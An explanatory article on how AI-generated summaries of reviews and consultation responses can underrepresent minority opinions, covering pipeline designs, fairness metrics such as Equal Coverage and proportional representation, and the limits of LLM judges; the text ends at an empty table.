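# How faithfully AI summaries represent the opinions of many people

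## How many opinions become one summary

An opinion summary is a text written by a language model, usually a few sentences long, that describes what many people think about one subject, such as a blender, a hotel or a proposed law. A language model is a program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. The reviews, comments or replies being summarized are called the source opinions, and there may be a dozen or a hundred thousand of them.

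Most people encounter these summaries while shopping. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) reports that Amazon introduced them on 14 August 2023 and that Walmart, Best Buy, Yelp and the Apple and Google app stores have since followed, generally placing the summary above the reviews. Tripadvisor summarises hotel reviews, and Google Maps summarises reviews of restaurants, shops and hotels under the label "Summarized with Gemini".

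Governments have taken up the same technique for public consultations, in which anyone may comment on a proposed policy. The UK government runs about 600 a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The Incubator, a technical team inside government, built a tool called Consult to find common themes in the responses. Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*, reports that it grouped more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in around two hours. Departments now join a waitlist for the tool, and its full rollout is due in 2027, according to the government's registration page, *Consult* (2026). Organisers of online surveys and deliberations, where participants comment on a shared question, also have to summarise free-text responses, but on a smaller scale.

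The main argument for summarising opinions is that there are often too many to read. In *OpinioRAG*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2025) collected Tripadvisor reviews of 500 hotels, about 1,500 per hotel. They also cite earlier work in which people typically skim a few reviews, often fewer than ten. It is therefore usually fairer to compare a summary with reading ten opinions than with reading them all.

### Who writes in

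People choose whether to review a product, and what moves them to do so (delight, anger, a reminder from the app) may be connected with what they think of it. Reviewers are therefore not a random sample of buyers, and even a perfectly faithful summary of their reviews describes customers in general, or the public, only indirectly. The sample texts in Google's *AI-powered review summaries*, a guide for developers, open with "People say" or "Visitors say", but the reviews only support claims about what people who reviewed the place say.

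In 2019 Amazon began letting customers leave a star rating without writing a review. When it launched its AI summaries, it said the change was meant to increase the range and diversity of reviewers. But the summaries draw on what customers frequently mention in written reviews, so customers who leave only a star rating affect the star average but not the summary.

Each platform then sets rules about which opinions qualify. According to PhocusWire, a travel-industry news site, Booking.com accepts reviews only from guests who booked through it and stayed, and it writes a summary once a property has 15 text reviews from the past three years. Tripadvisor doesn't require proof of stay and uses reviews from the past 12 months. A complaint from 14 months ago would therefore still count on Booking.com but not on Tripadvisor. Both windows are reasonable, since a hotel may or may not have changed in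 that time.

### One hundred reviews of one hotel

The later steps use an invented example of a hotel with 100 reviews from the past year. Eighty-six are from content guests, who gave four stars each. Six are from guests who fell ill after eating at the buffet and gave one star each. The other eight are fake five-star reviews, meaning that someone paid for them or made them up to change how the business looks.

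The star average is (86 × 4 + 6 × 1 + 8 × 5) / 100 = 3.9, with every review weighted equally. Without the fake reviews it would be 3.8, and without the ill guests' reviews (but with the fakes) it would be 4.1, so both groups affect the average in proportion to their number. But a reader can't tell from the 3.9 that anyone was ill, because a hotel with slightly small rooms and no illness could have the same score.

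The next table counts the mentions of each topic in the reviews. Some satisfied guests mention several topics, while others write only "lovely week" and mention none. All the mentions are favourable except those by the six ill guests.

| Theme | Content guests (86) | Ill guests (6) | Fake reviews (8) | All mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 38 | 0 | 8 | 46 |
| Rooms | 34 | 0 | 8 | 42 |
| Location | 31 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
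| Food | 24 | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| Cleanliness | 16 | 0 | 8 | 24 |

### The first design: themes, then text

A theme is a topic that a system finds in many source opinions. In the first of the two main designs, software finds the themes and tallies opinion on each before a model writes the summary.

The fullest public description of Amazon's system for summarizing reviews is a few paragraphs in *Going beyond AI assistants*, a blog post from AWS, the company's cloud division. Traditional machine-learning software extracts keywords from the reviews and scores their sentiment, that is, whether the reviewer speaks well or badly of the thing. A small language model, cheaper to run than a large one, then writes the paragraph. Shoppers also see a list of features, marked with a green check for positive sentiment, an orange minus sign for negative and grey for neutral.

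According to Zhai and Ching, the software picks the keywords that reviews mention most often, codes each mention as positive or negative, and combines these codes into one label per keyword. Reviews that mention none of the chosen keywords drop out of the calculation, which is the main difference from a star average. This is partly their reconstruction, since the AWS post does not state it explicitly. But leaving out these reviews seems unavoidable, because software cannot score a guest's opinion of the food from a review that never mentions food.

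In the resulting list for the invented hotel, staff, rooms, location and cleanliness are all positive. Food has 24 favourable mentions and 6 unfavourable ones, so it probably gets a positive label too, or at worst a neutral one. The "lovely week" guests have no influence on the list. The fake reviews, 8 per cent of the total, supply a third of the mentions of cleanliness.

Reviewers use many words for the same thing, so a summary depends heavily on how far those words are merged. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (Boytsov, DeGenova and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the furniture retailer Wayfair. In a set of 11.8 million reviews, it reduced 178,054 distinct topics, or aspects, to 19,014. The system leaves frequent topics unchanged and uses a language model to merge rarer ones into broader topics, so "packaging condition" may become "delivery". It then keeps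 the five most frequent topics for each product.

In the hotel example, these two rules hide the reports of illness either way. If "food poisoning" is merged into "food", the 24 satisfied diners outnumber the six who fell ill. If it stays separate as "illness", it ranks sixth with six mentions and is left off a list of five. Both steps work as their designers intended, which was to remove clutter, but counting mentions does not distinguish six reports of the same illness from clutter.

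Some systems use a fixed list of themes instead of drawing them from the reviews. *Revolutionizing Travel Reviews* (Varuni G. and Raja H., 2024) describes how Tripadvisor's machine-learning team chose a set of hotel attributes, including cleanliness and value, based on a survey of 6,000 users about what they look for. One model finds quotes that match each attribute, a second filters them for relevance, and GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, writes a summary for each attribute and then an overview. Each attribute also gets a one-word verdict representing the majority view. A fixed list makes hotels easy to compare, but a complaint that fits no attribute may be left out. In a more recent statement to the British consumer group Which? (2026), Tripadvisor instead described identifying "the most common themes" in reviews, which may mean the method has changed or only that the description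 is looser.

Apple chooses topics differently for its App Store summaries. One language model splits each review into single points, and another gives each point a topic. The system then favours topics about the app itself over what Apple calls out-of-app experience, so a complaint about bad food in a food-delivery app's reviews is less likely to be included. Apple also selects points that are consistent with the app's overall rating. This guards against a summary that sounds much harsher than the score, but presumably also makes a serious complaint about a well-rated app less likely to appear.

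Counting can also work in a minority's favour. *RevieWeaver* (Adhikary, Alqudah and Udayashankar, 2025) describes Best Buy's system, which ranks praise and complaints separately. It passes on the ten most frequent positive features and the ten most frequent negative ones, each with up to ten quotes. Its designers had noticed that complaints are hard to find when reviews are overwhelmingly positive. Under this rule, the ill guests' six mentions would no longer compete with the 46 mentions of the staff, and would top the list of complaints because they are the only ones on it. GetYourGuide, which sells tours, follows a simpler rule of always including the most common criticism in its summaries, a product director told PhocusWire.

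The last choice in this design is what to give the model that writes the summary. According to Zhai and Ching, Amazon's model works from keywords and their average sentiment, so it can't recover a detail that the tally has lost. Best Buy's model also receives quotes. Wayfair's receives up to 200 reviews, picked to match the top five topics when a product has more than 200. All 100 of the hotel's reviews would fit within that limit, so the model could still mention the illness if its instructions to focus on the most frequent topics allowed it.

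### Consultations: themes with officials in the middle

Consult follows the themes-first design with language models at every step, and it produces a dashboard of counts that officials use to write their report. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, published the steps in May 2025. The model first classifies each reply as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then extracts themes from batches of replies, grouped by that position, and merges the lists from all the batches. Next it rewords themes that imply a stance into neutral ones. Before the final step, policy officials review the proposed themes and can add, edit or remove them. The model then assigns each reply to any themes that fit.

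Because the wording is neutral, a theme such as "freedom of choice" can include replies from people who want more of it and people who think it is overrated. Officials need the agree-or-disagree labels, or the replies themselves, to tell these views apart.

In a trial on a consultation about disability benefits, reviewers checked 70,738 responses and marked 4.5 per cent of them as making a real point that no listed theme covered. Incubator for AI was right to take this as reassurance that the list had missed no common theme, but it also means that about 3,200 responses made a point missing from the theme counts. When the team checked whether human corrections changed the ranking of themes, it left out themes with under 5 per cent of responses because it thought rare themes would matter less to the overall interpretation. The six ill guests would be just enough to meet that threshold, but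 four would fall below it.

The order in which opinions arrive can also affect the summary. The survey tool in *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) sorts answers into themes as they come in. The model is instructed to use existing themes before creating new ones, though it may add a theme when the current ones don't capture an answer's core ideas. Early answers therefore shape the themes used for later ones, and a later answer that differs slightly from an existing theme will tend to be sorted under it.

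One safeguard is to link the summary to the original words. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, processed 4,322 submissions to a European Commission consultation and attached at least one verbatim quote to every topic they extracted. An official can then check that a respondent made the point, but this check doesn't reveal points the model missed.

### The second design: opinions straight to the model

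The alternative is to give a large language model the opinions themselves and ask for a summary. The model reads and writes in one pass, with no separate software to count anything. Any weighing of views happens inside the model, so nobody can inspect it as a table.

This is simple to build and may be enough for a few dozen opinions, but length becomes a problem with larger collections. The hotels that Nayeem and Rafiei studied averaged 207,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of review text each, the length of a long book. Some models can take in that much, but it costs money for every hotel and every update, and a model may miss one important remark among thousands of irrelevant ones.

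The common solution is to summarize only a sample of the opinions, so which ones are included depends on chance. Suppose we take 20 of the hotel's 100 reviews at random. On average, 1.2 of them will come from ill guests, in proportion to their share of the reviews. But the probability that the sample contains none of the six is C(94, 20) / C(100, 20), the number of samples of 20 that exclude them divided by the number of all possible samples, or about 25 per cent. In about one draw out of four, then, even an attentive model could not mention the illness, while the content guests are always represented in the sample.

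Nayeem and Rafiei's system searches the reviews before summarising them. It takes a list of queries, such as "room" or "ocean views", retrieves the most relevant review sentences for each, and passes only those to the model. A query about food safety would quickly find the six guests' comments. Without one, their comments would reach the model only if the "food" query retrieved them. The choice of queries therefore affects what the summary can include, much as the choice of themes does in the first design.

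Adhikary and colleagues, engineers at Best Buy, compared the two designs on 167 products. They had the same model write one summary from all the reviews in their dataset, which held a random 1 per cent of each product's total, and another from the ranked features and quotes. A second language model then scored both for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The summaries written from all the reviews scored slightly higher on each criterion, for instance 4.13 against 4.07 for relevance, but the gaps were far smaller than the variation between products. This is a good reason to choose the cheaper method, but weak evidence about representation, because none of the criteria measures whose opinions the summary includes.

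### Choosing the words

In both designs, a model ends up having to describe proportions in words, usually without numbers. For the invented hotel, it might write, "Guests praise the friendly staff, comfortable rooms and convenient location, and many enjoy the food." It might instead write, "Most guests enjoyed their stay, but several became ill after eating at the buffet." Both summaries are true of the reviews. A third version, "Guests like the food, though a few had a less positive experience", is also defensible, but a parent choosing a hotel would learn almost nothing from it.

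Real summaries vary in the same way. In one of Google's sample texts, for a hotel in Seattle, the complaint has its own paragraph: "Some reviews mention the rooms can be noisy." In Wayfair's sample, for a blender, the complaint that some buyers find the machine a bit loud shares a sentence with the claim that its quality makes up for it. The difference matters little for a blender but can be serious for a hotel. Which? found that several of Tripadvisor's summaries left out guests' reports of food poisoning. Tripadvisor disputes this and says it withholds the summary where travellers warn of serious safety incidents "such as death, drugging or sexual assault".

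## How to measure whom a summary represents

Several summaries of the invented hotel's reviews can all be true, including one that leaves out the six guests who fell ill. Judging which is more faithful requires a rule for how a summary should treat different groups of reviewers, and a way to apply that rule to more summaries than anyone could compare with their sources by hand. Researchers have proposed several rules, but the same summary can pass one and fail another, and the tools for applying them have large errors.

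### Comparing a summary with a reference

For about twenty years, researchers usually tested a summarization system by comparing its output with a reference summary that a person had written from the same texts. ROUGE, introduced in 2004, counts the words or sequences of words that the two summaries share. BERTScore, from 2020, uses a language model to compare meanings, so "cosy" can count as a match for "comfortable".

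Neither score uses information about who held which opinion. If the reference for the hotel mentions the staff, the rooms and the illness, a summary that omits the rooms loses about as many points as one that omits the illness. If the person who wrote the reference left out the illness, mentioning it lowers a summary's score.

In *Fairness for Whom?* (2021), Shandilya, Dash and colleagues tested ROUGE on tweets about the 2016 US presidential election. They built 15-tweet summaries with a known bias from a set of 50 tweets, split almost evenly among pro-Democratic, pro-Republican and neutral. A summary with twelve pro-Republican tweets and no pro-Democratic ones got nearly the same ROUGE score as one with six of each. Across three batches of summaries, one about the MeToo movement, the correlation between the ROUGE score and the share of readers who called a summary very fair was between 0.51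 and 0.64. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) So ROUGE carries some information about fairness, but these figures are rough because they come from six readers and six to eight summaries per batch.

The reference may also be unfair itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, compared human-written reference summaries of Amazon reviews with summaries by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. When they scored the summaries by matching words, 95 per cent of the human summaries underrepresented at least one group of reviewers, against 68 per cent of the model's. They concluded that people did worse than the model, but that conclusion depends on the scoring method. With a neural scoring model instead of word matching, the figures were 92 and 93 per cent. By either measure,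 the references are a poor standard of fairness.

One reason may be that people can't keep count of opinions while they read. Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, proposed a score that needs no reference. For a summary of n statements about m reviews, it is

opinion prevalence = (number of review–statement pairs in which the review implies the statement) / (m × n)

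A statement scores zero if it repeats an earlier one or follows merely from buying the product (such as "It is a shoe"). On Amazon products with only eight reviews each, human summaries scored between 0.22 and 0.24. Sentences drawn at random from the reviews scored 0.18 to 0.19, and an algorithm that chose sentences to maximize the score reached 0.47. The human writers weren't trying to maximize prevalence, so their scores don't make them bad summarizers, but their summaries are an unreliable record of how common each opinion was.

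Overlap scores work better when researchers compare a summary directly with its sources. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, had annotators mark the key points in political articles, then built 370 summaries from known selections of those points, so they knew how much each summary left out. The correlation with true coverage was 0.47 for ROUGE, 0.53 for BERTScore and 0.71 for a language model acting as judge. But when the task was to pick the more complete of two summaries, ROUGE was right 78 per cent of the time, BERTScore 82 per cent and the language model 74 per cent. Completeness is not the same as fairness, since a summary that omits a third of the points may have dropped them evenly from everyone or all from one group.

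### Proportional representation

Proportional representation is the standard that each group's share of the summary should match its share of the source opinions. The groups might be political parties, star ratings or men and women. Zhang and colleagues turned the standard into numbers. Let p(v) be group v's share of the words in the source and q(v) its share of the words in the summary. The summary underrepresents the group if

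q(v) < τ × p(v)

where τ is a tolerance between 0 and 1, which they set at 0.8. A group that wrote half of the source text is therefore entitled to at least 40 per cent of the summary. Their Binary Unfair Rate is the percentage of summaries that underrepresent at least one group. Their Unfair Error Rate measures the average shortfall over the r groups:

Unfair Error Rate = (1/r) × Σ max(0, p(v) − q(v))

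Labels on the source texts give p(v) directly, but q(v) is harder to estimate because a language model writes in its own words and one sentence may draw on several people. In the word-matching version, each word of the summary counts for every group whose texts contain it, so "good" may count for both the satisfied and the dissatisfied. The neural versions score how close the summary is to each group's texts and convert the scores into shares. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.91 between one neural version and human evaluation, but they chose a setting for the conversion because it agreed well with that same evaluation, which will have inflated the correlation.

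By the Binary Unfair Rate, about three-quarters of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair. This standard was hard to meet, partly because each summary covered only eight reviews, grouped by star rating from one to five. A lone three-star review formed its own group and, if the reviews were equally long, had to account for at least 10 per cent of a very short summary. A summary can fail in more ways when there are more groups. On US Supreme Court transcripts, with up to ten speakers each, the rate was above 95 per cent for every model tested.

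### Equal Coverage and Coverage Parity

*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) objects that proportional representation ignores repetition. If 60 of 100 guests praise the view, one sentence about the view covers all 60, and giving them 60 per cent of the text would mean repeating the point. The paper proposes measuring how many of the reviews in each group a summary sentence covers, regardless of its length.

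Their calculation starts with GPT-3.5 splitting the summary into simple statements of one fact each, after which software removes near-duplicates. The software also cuts each source text into chunks of up to 100 words. An entailment model, which is a small language model trained to estimate whether one text implies another, then gives the probability that each chunk implies each statement. The highest probability among a review's chunks becomes P(i, j), the probability that statement j covers review i. With n statements, the coverage of review i is

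c(i) = (1/n) × Σ P(i, j)

Averaging c(i) over all the reviews gives the overall coverage C, and averaging it over the reviews in group k gives C(k). With K groups,

Equal Coverage = (1/K) × Σ |C − C(k)|

Despite the name, a higher value means less equal coverage, and zero is perfect.

Coverage in this formula is the share of the summary that a review supports, not the share of the review that the summary contains. A guest with ten complaints, one of which made it into the summary, gets the same coverage as a guest who made only that one complaint. The formula therefore doesn't account for the nine complaints that the summary left out.

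Coverage Parity applies the same idea to a whole collection of summaries. For each review, it takes the difference between that review's coverage and the overall coverage in the same summary, c(i) − C. Averaging these differences over all reviews of group k in the collection gives D(k), and

Coverage Parity = (1/K) × Σ |D(k)|

A system might favour satisfied customers in half of its summaries and dissatisfied ones in the other half, by the same amount. Its Equal Coverage would be poor in every summary, but its Coverage Parity would be close to zero because the errors cancel out. A system that always favours dissatisfied customers scores badly on both, and the sign of D(k) shows which group it favours. Coverage Parity is useful to a company checking its system as a whole, but a good score doesn't mean that the summary for any one hotel is balanced.

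Researchers have since applied both measures to more than reviews and news. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) applies them to the answers of AI search engines, and treats each source as a separate group when computing Equal Coverage.

In a small human evaluation of Equal Coverage, Li and colleagues chose 25 sets of eight Amazon reviews on which their measure and proportional representation disagreed. Three annotators rated each summary as leaning negative, fair or leaning positive. Their ratings agreed more with Equal Coverage in 17 cases and with proportional representation in eight. But Li and colleagues had instructed them to work out what proportion of the distinct positive opinions and of the distinct negative opinions the summary mentioned, and to call it fair if the two were about equal. That criterion is much closer to Equal Coverage than to proportional representation. Li and colleagues accurately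 claim only that their measure aligns more with their own definition of fairness. The test doesn't show that people would prefer that definition without these instructions.

Even with these instructions, the annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. Zhang and colleagues had found 0.41 when annotators rated fairness more freely. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) trained models on Equal Coverage in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* and found 0.40 when raters chose the fairer of two summaries.

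Equal Coverage and proportional representation are almost unrelated in practice. Across four models and five datasets, most correlations between them were within 0.1 of zero. Google's Gemma2-27b was the fairest model overall by Equal Coverage, but GPT-3.5 was the fairest by proportional representation.

Equal Coverage also depends on its entailment model. Li and colleagues wrote that they knew of no dataset for checking such models on reviews, but Malon had released one the year before. It contains 1,920 pairs, each with a review and a summary sentence, labelled by crowdworkers. The best method on it was an entailment model of the same type, which was about 80 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Malon reached that accuracy only by counting probabilities as low as 0.04 as support. The model evidently gives low probabilities to some loose paraphrases that people accept.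 Because Equal Coverage averages these raw probabilities, a review that plainly supports a statement may add very little to the score.

Li and colleagues checked whether swapping one entailment model for another changed how systems ranked. On Amazon reviews, the ranking by Equal Coverage hardly changed. On political tweets the ranking changed more, and for Coverage Parity two of the three pairs of entailment models produced practically unrelated rankings.

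### Three summaries of one hotel

The hotel has 94 favourable reviews and six from guests who fell ill. The favourable reviews include the eight fakes, which the software can't recognize. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all reviews are equally long, that each statement takes up equal space and represents one group, and that the entailment model returns 1 if a review makes the point and 0 if it doesn't. As before, there are 46 mentions of staff, 42 of rooms, 31 of location and 24 of good food.

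| | Staff, rooms, location | Staff, rooms, illness | Staff, rooms, location, food, illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill guests' share of the text | 0% | 33% | 20% |
| Underrepresented at τ = 0.8 | Ill guests | Satisfied guests | Nobody |
| Unfair Error Rate | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Coverage of favourable reviews | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Coverage of ill guests' reviews | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Equal Coverage (0 is best) | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
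| Opinion prevalence (1 is best) | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The summary in the middle column meets the standard of equal coverage almost exactly, but it fails the standard of proportional space. A satisfied guest's review supports on average (46 + 42) / (94 × 3) = 0.31 of the summary's statements, and an ill guest's review supports one in three, or 0.33. Satisfied guests wrote 94 per cent of the reviews, so at a tolerance of 0.8 their views should fill at least 0.8 × 94 = 75 per cent of the text, but they fill 67 per cent.

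The summary that leaves out the illness has the best Unfair Error Rate of the three. In a summary of three statements, the ill guests' share of the text can be either zero or a third, and zero is closer to their 6 per cent. A measure of distance from proportionality can therefore give a short summary a better score for leaving out a small group. The longest summary passes the proportional test because it adds two statements of praise, but those statements make its Equal Coverage worse.

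Another reason the middle summary has excellent Equal Coverage is that the six guests had the same complaint, and a group is easier to cover when its members agree. If they had six different complaints and the summary mentioned only one, the average coverage of their reviews would fall from 0.33 to 0.06, and Equal Coverage would worsen from 0.01 to 0.13.

### Rival standards of fidelity

Much of the disagreement between the formulas comes from different ideas of what a faithful summary is. One reason to give space in proportion to share is that people who read only the summary will probably take emphasis as a sign of frequency. Zhang and colleagues made proportional space their default because a summary should compress the source but keep its distribution. Proportional space also stops a vocal few from dominating, but it works less well for short texts, as the hotel example shows.

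However, a summary can state how common an opinion is without giving it a proportional amount of space. "Six of 100 reviewers reported falling ill" gives the exact share in one sentence. Numerical claims like this are also easier to check. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) evaluates a tool that answers questions about residents' comments, and notes that a question like "What issues do residents care about?" has no verifiable answer. In the evaluation, the tool therefore estimates what percentage of comments concern each of 20 topics, and these estimates are compared with a trained classifier's results for the whole collection.

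In a debate between two parties, readers may want equal space for both sides whatever their numbers. That rule would suit the hotel poorly, because six guests would get half of the text. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) scored 13 models on both equal and proportional space, using news stories from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. Equal Fairness is the gap between the largest and smallest group's share of the summary's sentences. Ratio Fairness is the distance between the political mix of the sources and that of the summary. The study also measured neutral tone and two aspects of how summaries treat the people and organizations in the stories. No family of models did best on all five measures.

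Equal Coverage gives each opinion the same chance of being covered, whichever group it comes from. This is attractive when many people repeat one another, as in most reviews. But someone has to choose the groups first. Sorting the hotel's guests by satisfaction makes the missing illness obvious, while sorting by home country would probably hide it, because the six guests could come from anywhere.

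Readers, too, sometimes care about opinions more than about groups. For the election tweets, the six readers' fairness ratings followed the balance between the parties. Their ratings for the MeToo tweets were unrelated to the balance between men and women, and they mostly explained them by how the summaries represented opinions. Shandilya and colleagues therefore built a measure that needs no groups. Readers list the distinct opinions in the source and score how well the summary represents each one, from −1 to 1. The summary's bias is the inequality among those scores, measured by the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. This bias had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.94 with the share of readers who called a summary very unfair, well above the figures for ROUGE. Some of that agreement was to be expected, however, because the same six people made both sets of judgements.

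Another standard requires a summary to mention every view at least once. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting τ to 0 for this purpose, but every summary would then pass their formula, since no share can be below zero, so τ needs to be slightly higher. This standard suits an official who wants to know which arguments a consultation has raised, because repeating an argument doesn't make it better. A hundred reviews may contain few enough views to list, but 50,000 consultation replies contain too many. The standard also requires the summary to include any view that someone has planted. Justified representation, an idea from voting theory, limits the guarantee to groups above a certain size.

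The remaining possibility is to weight opinions by how serious they are. US law does something like this for proposed federal rules. Anyone may comment, and the agency must answer the significant comments, so a comment's substance matters rather than how many people sent it. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built on such comments, finds that companies write mainly about costs, law firms about the agency's legal authority and trade unions about safety, and that no group raises every concern. A summary that weights opinions by the number of people who hold them could omit a legal objection that only one firm had noticed.

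None of the scores above measures seriousness, which is surely the standard that matters most to a parent choosing a hotel. Adding a weight for seriousness to any of the formulas would be easy, but choosing the weights would be hard, and would still involve judgement if a language model did it. *When Models Disagree* (2026) argues that the choice of model and the wording of the prompt change how public comments are labelled, much as a change of human labeller would, and recommends recording which model produced each label.

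### Language models as judges

Instead of using a formula, people can read a summary and judge it themselves. Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores the summaries instead. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well this works, using the DeliberationBank dataset.

The team collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions, 3,000 opinions in all. Five of the questions had two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five were open, such as how AI has changed the respondent's life. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, wrote 750 summaries of samples of the opinions. Another 4,500 people, six per summary, then wrote their own view on the question and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria: how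 far it reflected their perspective (representativeness), how much useful information it gave, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. Each person also compared the summary with a second one on the same question.

The strength of this design is that people judge whether a summary represents them rather than whether it looks fair to an outsider. However, the opinions that the models summarized did not include the raters' own. Someone may therefore have given a low score because the summary dropped their view, or because nobody in a sample of ten held it.

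The team then gave general-purpose language models the same material and instructions. Without examples in the prompt, the correlation between the models' judgements and the human ones never exceeded 0.4. Even a correlation of 0.4 leaves 84 per cent of the variation in human ratings unexplained, because the share explained is the square of the correlation. On representativeness, the better models reached 0.30 to 0.35, and very small ones did poorly on everything. Adding examples helped a little, and GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representativeness when given five rated examples.

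Some of the gap may come from noise in the human ratings, which would limit how well any judge could match them. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so it is impossible to tell how closely two people with the same view would have agreed. The models were also from 2025.

A small study of legal texts suggests that newer models may not have solved the problem. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did, but their correlation with the average human score was only 0.16 to 0.33. The study concludes that the models' agreement reflects a pattern they share and does not show that their scores are right. But the humans' agreement on comprehensiveness was close to zero, so their scores were not a firm standard either.

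Individual judges are also inconsistent in ways that a single score doesn't show. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran the same judges several times on the same items and found that they gave conflicting ratings. In detecting factual inconsistencies in summaries, a single run of Meta's Llama 3.1 averaged 59 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Taking a majority vote over three runs raised this to 61 per cent. How well a judge could replace people varied greatly between datasets.

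These results are compatible with Ri and colleagues' correlation of 0.71, because their judge only had to estimate how many of an article's main points a summary contained. Predicting whether a particular person will feel represented is harder, since that depends on which points the person cares about and how much distortion they will tolerate. LLM judges are probably adequate for checking points against a text, but much less so as a substitute for asking people.

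*Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents deliberate on behalf of people. It measures representativeness by having a model choose between two statements from each agent's point of view. The model sees each pair in both orders, and verdicts that change with the order are discarded. This removes one kind of inconsistency, but it can't show that the people behind the agents would have chosen the same way.

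### A judge trained on human ratings

The DeliberationBank team's solution is DeliberationJudge, a version of the small language model DeBERTa that outputs numbers instead of text. It takes a question, one person's opinion and one summary, and scores the summary from 0 to 1 on each of the four criteria. The team trained it to match human scores on 3,600 of the 4,500 human responses and kept 900 for testing. To combine the ratings and comparisons, they left the ratings on their scale of 1 to 5, rescaled the comparisons to run from −1 to 7, and converted both with (score + 1) / 8.

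DeliberationJudge reached an overall correlation of about 0.48 with the human judgements in the test set. The next best judge in that comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20. DeliberationJudge is also faster, taking 0.03 seconds per judgement, while most of the language models take more than eight. Checking one summary against 1,000 opinions requires 1,000 judgements, which would take DeliberationJudge half a minute and most of the language models more than two hours.

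An overall correlation of 0.48 is still moderate, and the test was fairly easy for the judge. The team divided the responses at random, and each summary had six raters, so almost every summary in the test set also appeared in training with someone else's rating. The judge could therefore do well partly by learning which summaries people liked, without assessing whether a summary matched a given opinion.

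The team also checked whether DeliberationJudge ranks the five summarizing models in the same order as people do. The rank correlation was 1.00 for informativeness and 0.90 for both neutrality and policy approval, but only 0.60 for representativeness. A random order of five models would do at least that well 17.5 per cent of the time (21 of the 120 possible orders). *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) also compared five models, and correlations of 0.63 and 0.67 were not statistically significant. The evidence therefore only weakly supports the judge's ranking of models by how well they represent people. The differences between models are also small. When the team used DeliberationJudge to score 18 models, the best and the worst were 0.07 apart on the combined scale from 0 to 1. The study's findings on minority opinions also depend on this judge's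 scores.

On two questions outside the original ten, about phones in schools and flexible work, its correlation with human ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.20 for representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 for informativeness. The correlation for GPT-4.1, a much larger model trained on the same data, fell from 0.29 to 0.16 for representativeness. A new consultation usually has a new topic, so its organizers should expect a correlation nearer 0.20 than 0.48 unless they first pay people to rate summaries on that topic.

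## How minority views drop out

A minority opinion, meaning a view that few of the contributors hold, can disappear before a language model writes anything, as the six ill guests' complaint does when software merges it into "food" or a random sample misses it. But even a model that receives every opinion has to fit them into a few paragraphs, and rare views may be lost there too. The most direct test of this is a study of minority opinions by the DeliberationBank team, in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*

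### Two ways to define a minority

For two of their ten questions, the team recruited new participants in the United States and collected 1,000 opinions on each, up from 300, so that small groups would contain enough people to measure. One question asked whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative effect on the US economy and society. The other asked how AI had changed the respondent's life. Language models summarized all 1,000 opinions on a question at once. DeliberationJudge, a small model the team trained on human ratings, then scored how well each summary represented each opinion.

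Under one definition, the minority was the participants who said they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. The team put everyone who answered "no" or "not sure" in the other group. Participants had not seen each other's answers, so they may have been wrong about being outnumbered. The question was also about the whole country, while the summary covers only the 1,000 participants.

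The other definition covered opinions whose text was statistically unusual. Software turned each opinion into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The team sorted the tariff opinions by stance (positive, negative or neutral) and the AI opinions into eight topics. Within each group, they applied Local Outlier Factor, which compares how crowded the space is around an opinion with how crowded it is around its 20 nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means that the opinion sits among others like it, and a higher value means that it stands apart. On tariffs, the team selected the highest-scoring tenth of each stance group, a total of 108 opinions. Respondents selected by this method included one who valued tariffs for restarting conversations about race and one who used AI to help ferment kombucha.

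Neither definition captures a group that shares a dissenting view. Suppose the hotel had 1,000 reviews and 60 of them described the same illness. Each of the 60 would have many close neighbours, so the outlier method would probably miss them all. The method also works within each stance group, so people on the smaller side of the tariff question don't count as a minority just because they are outnumbered. The study is therefore informative about people who feel alone in their view or argue in unusual ways, but much less so about the smaller side of a divided consultation.

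### The size of the gaps

Minority opinions scored lower under both definitions. Each gap in the table is the average representativeness score of the other opinions minus the average score of the minority opinions. DeliberationJudge's 0-to-1 scale is hard to interpret, so the last column converts each gap into points on the human raters' 1-to-5 scale, where one point equals 0.125 on DeliberationJudge's scale.

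| Minority | Question | Gap (scale of 0 to 1) | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
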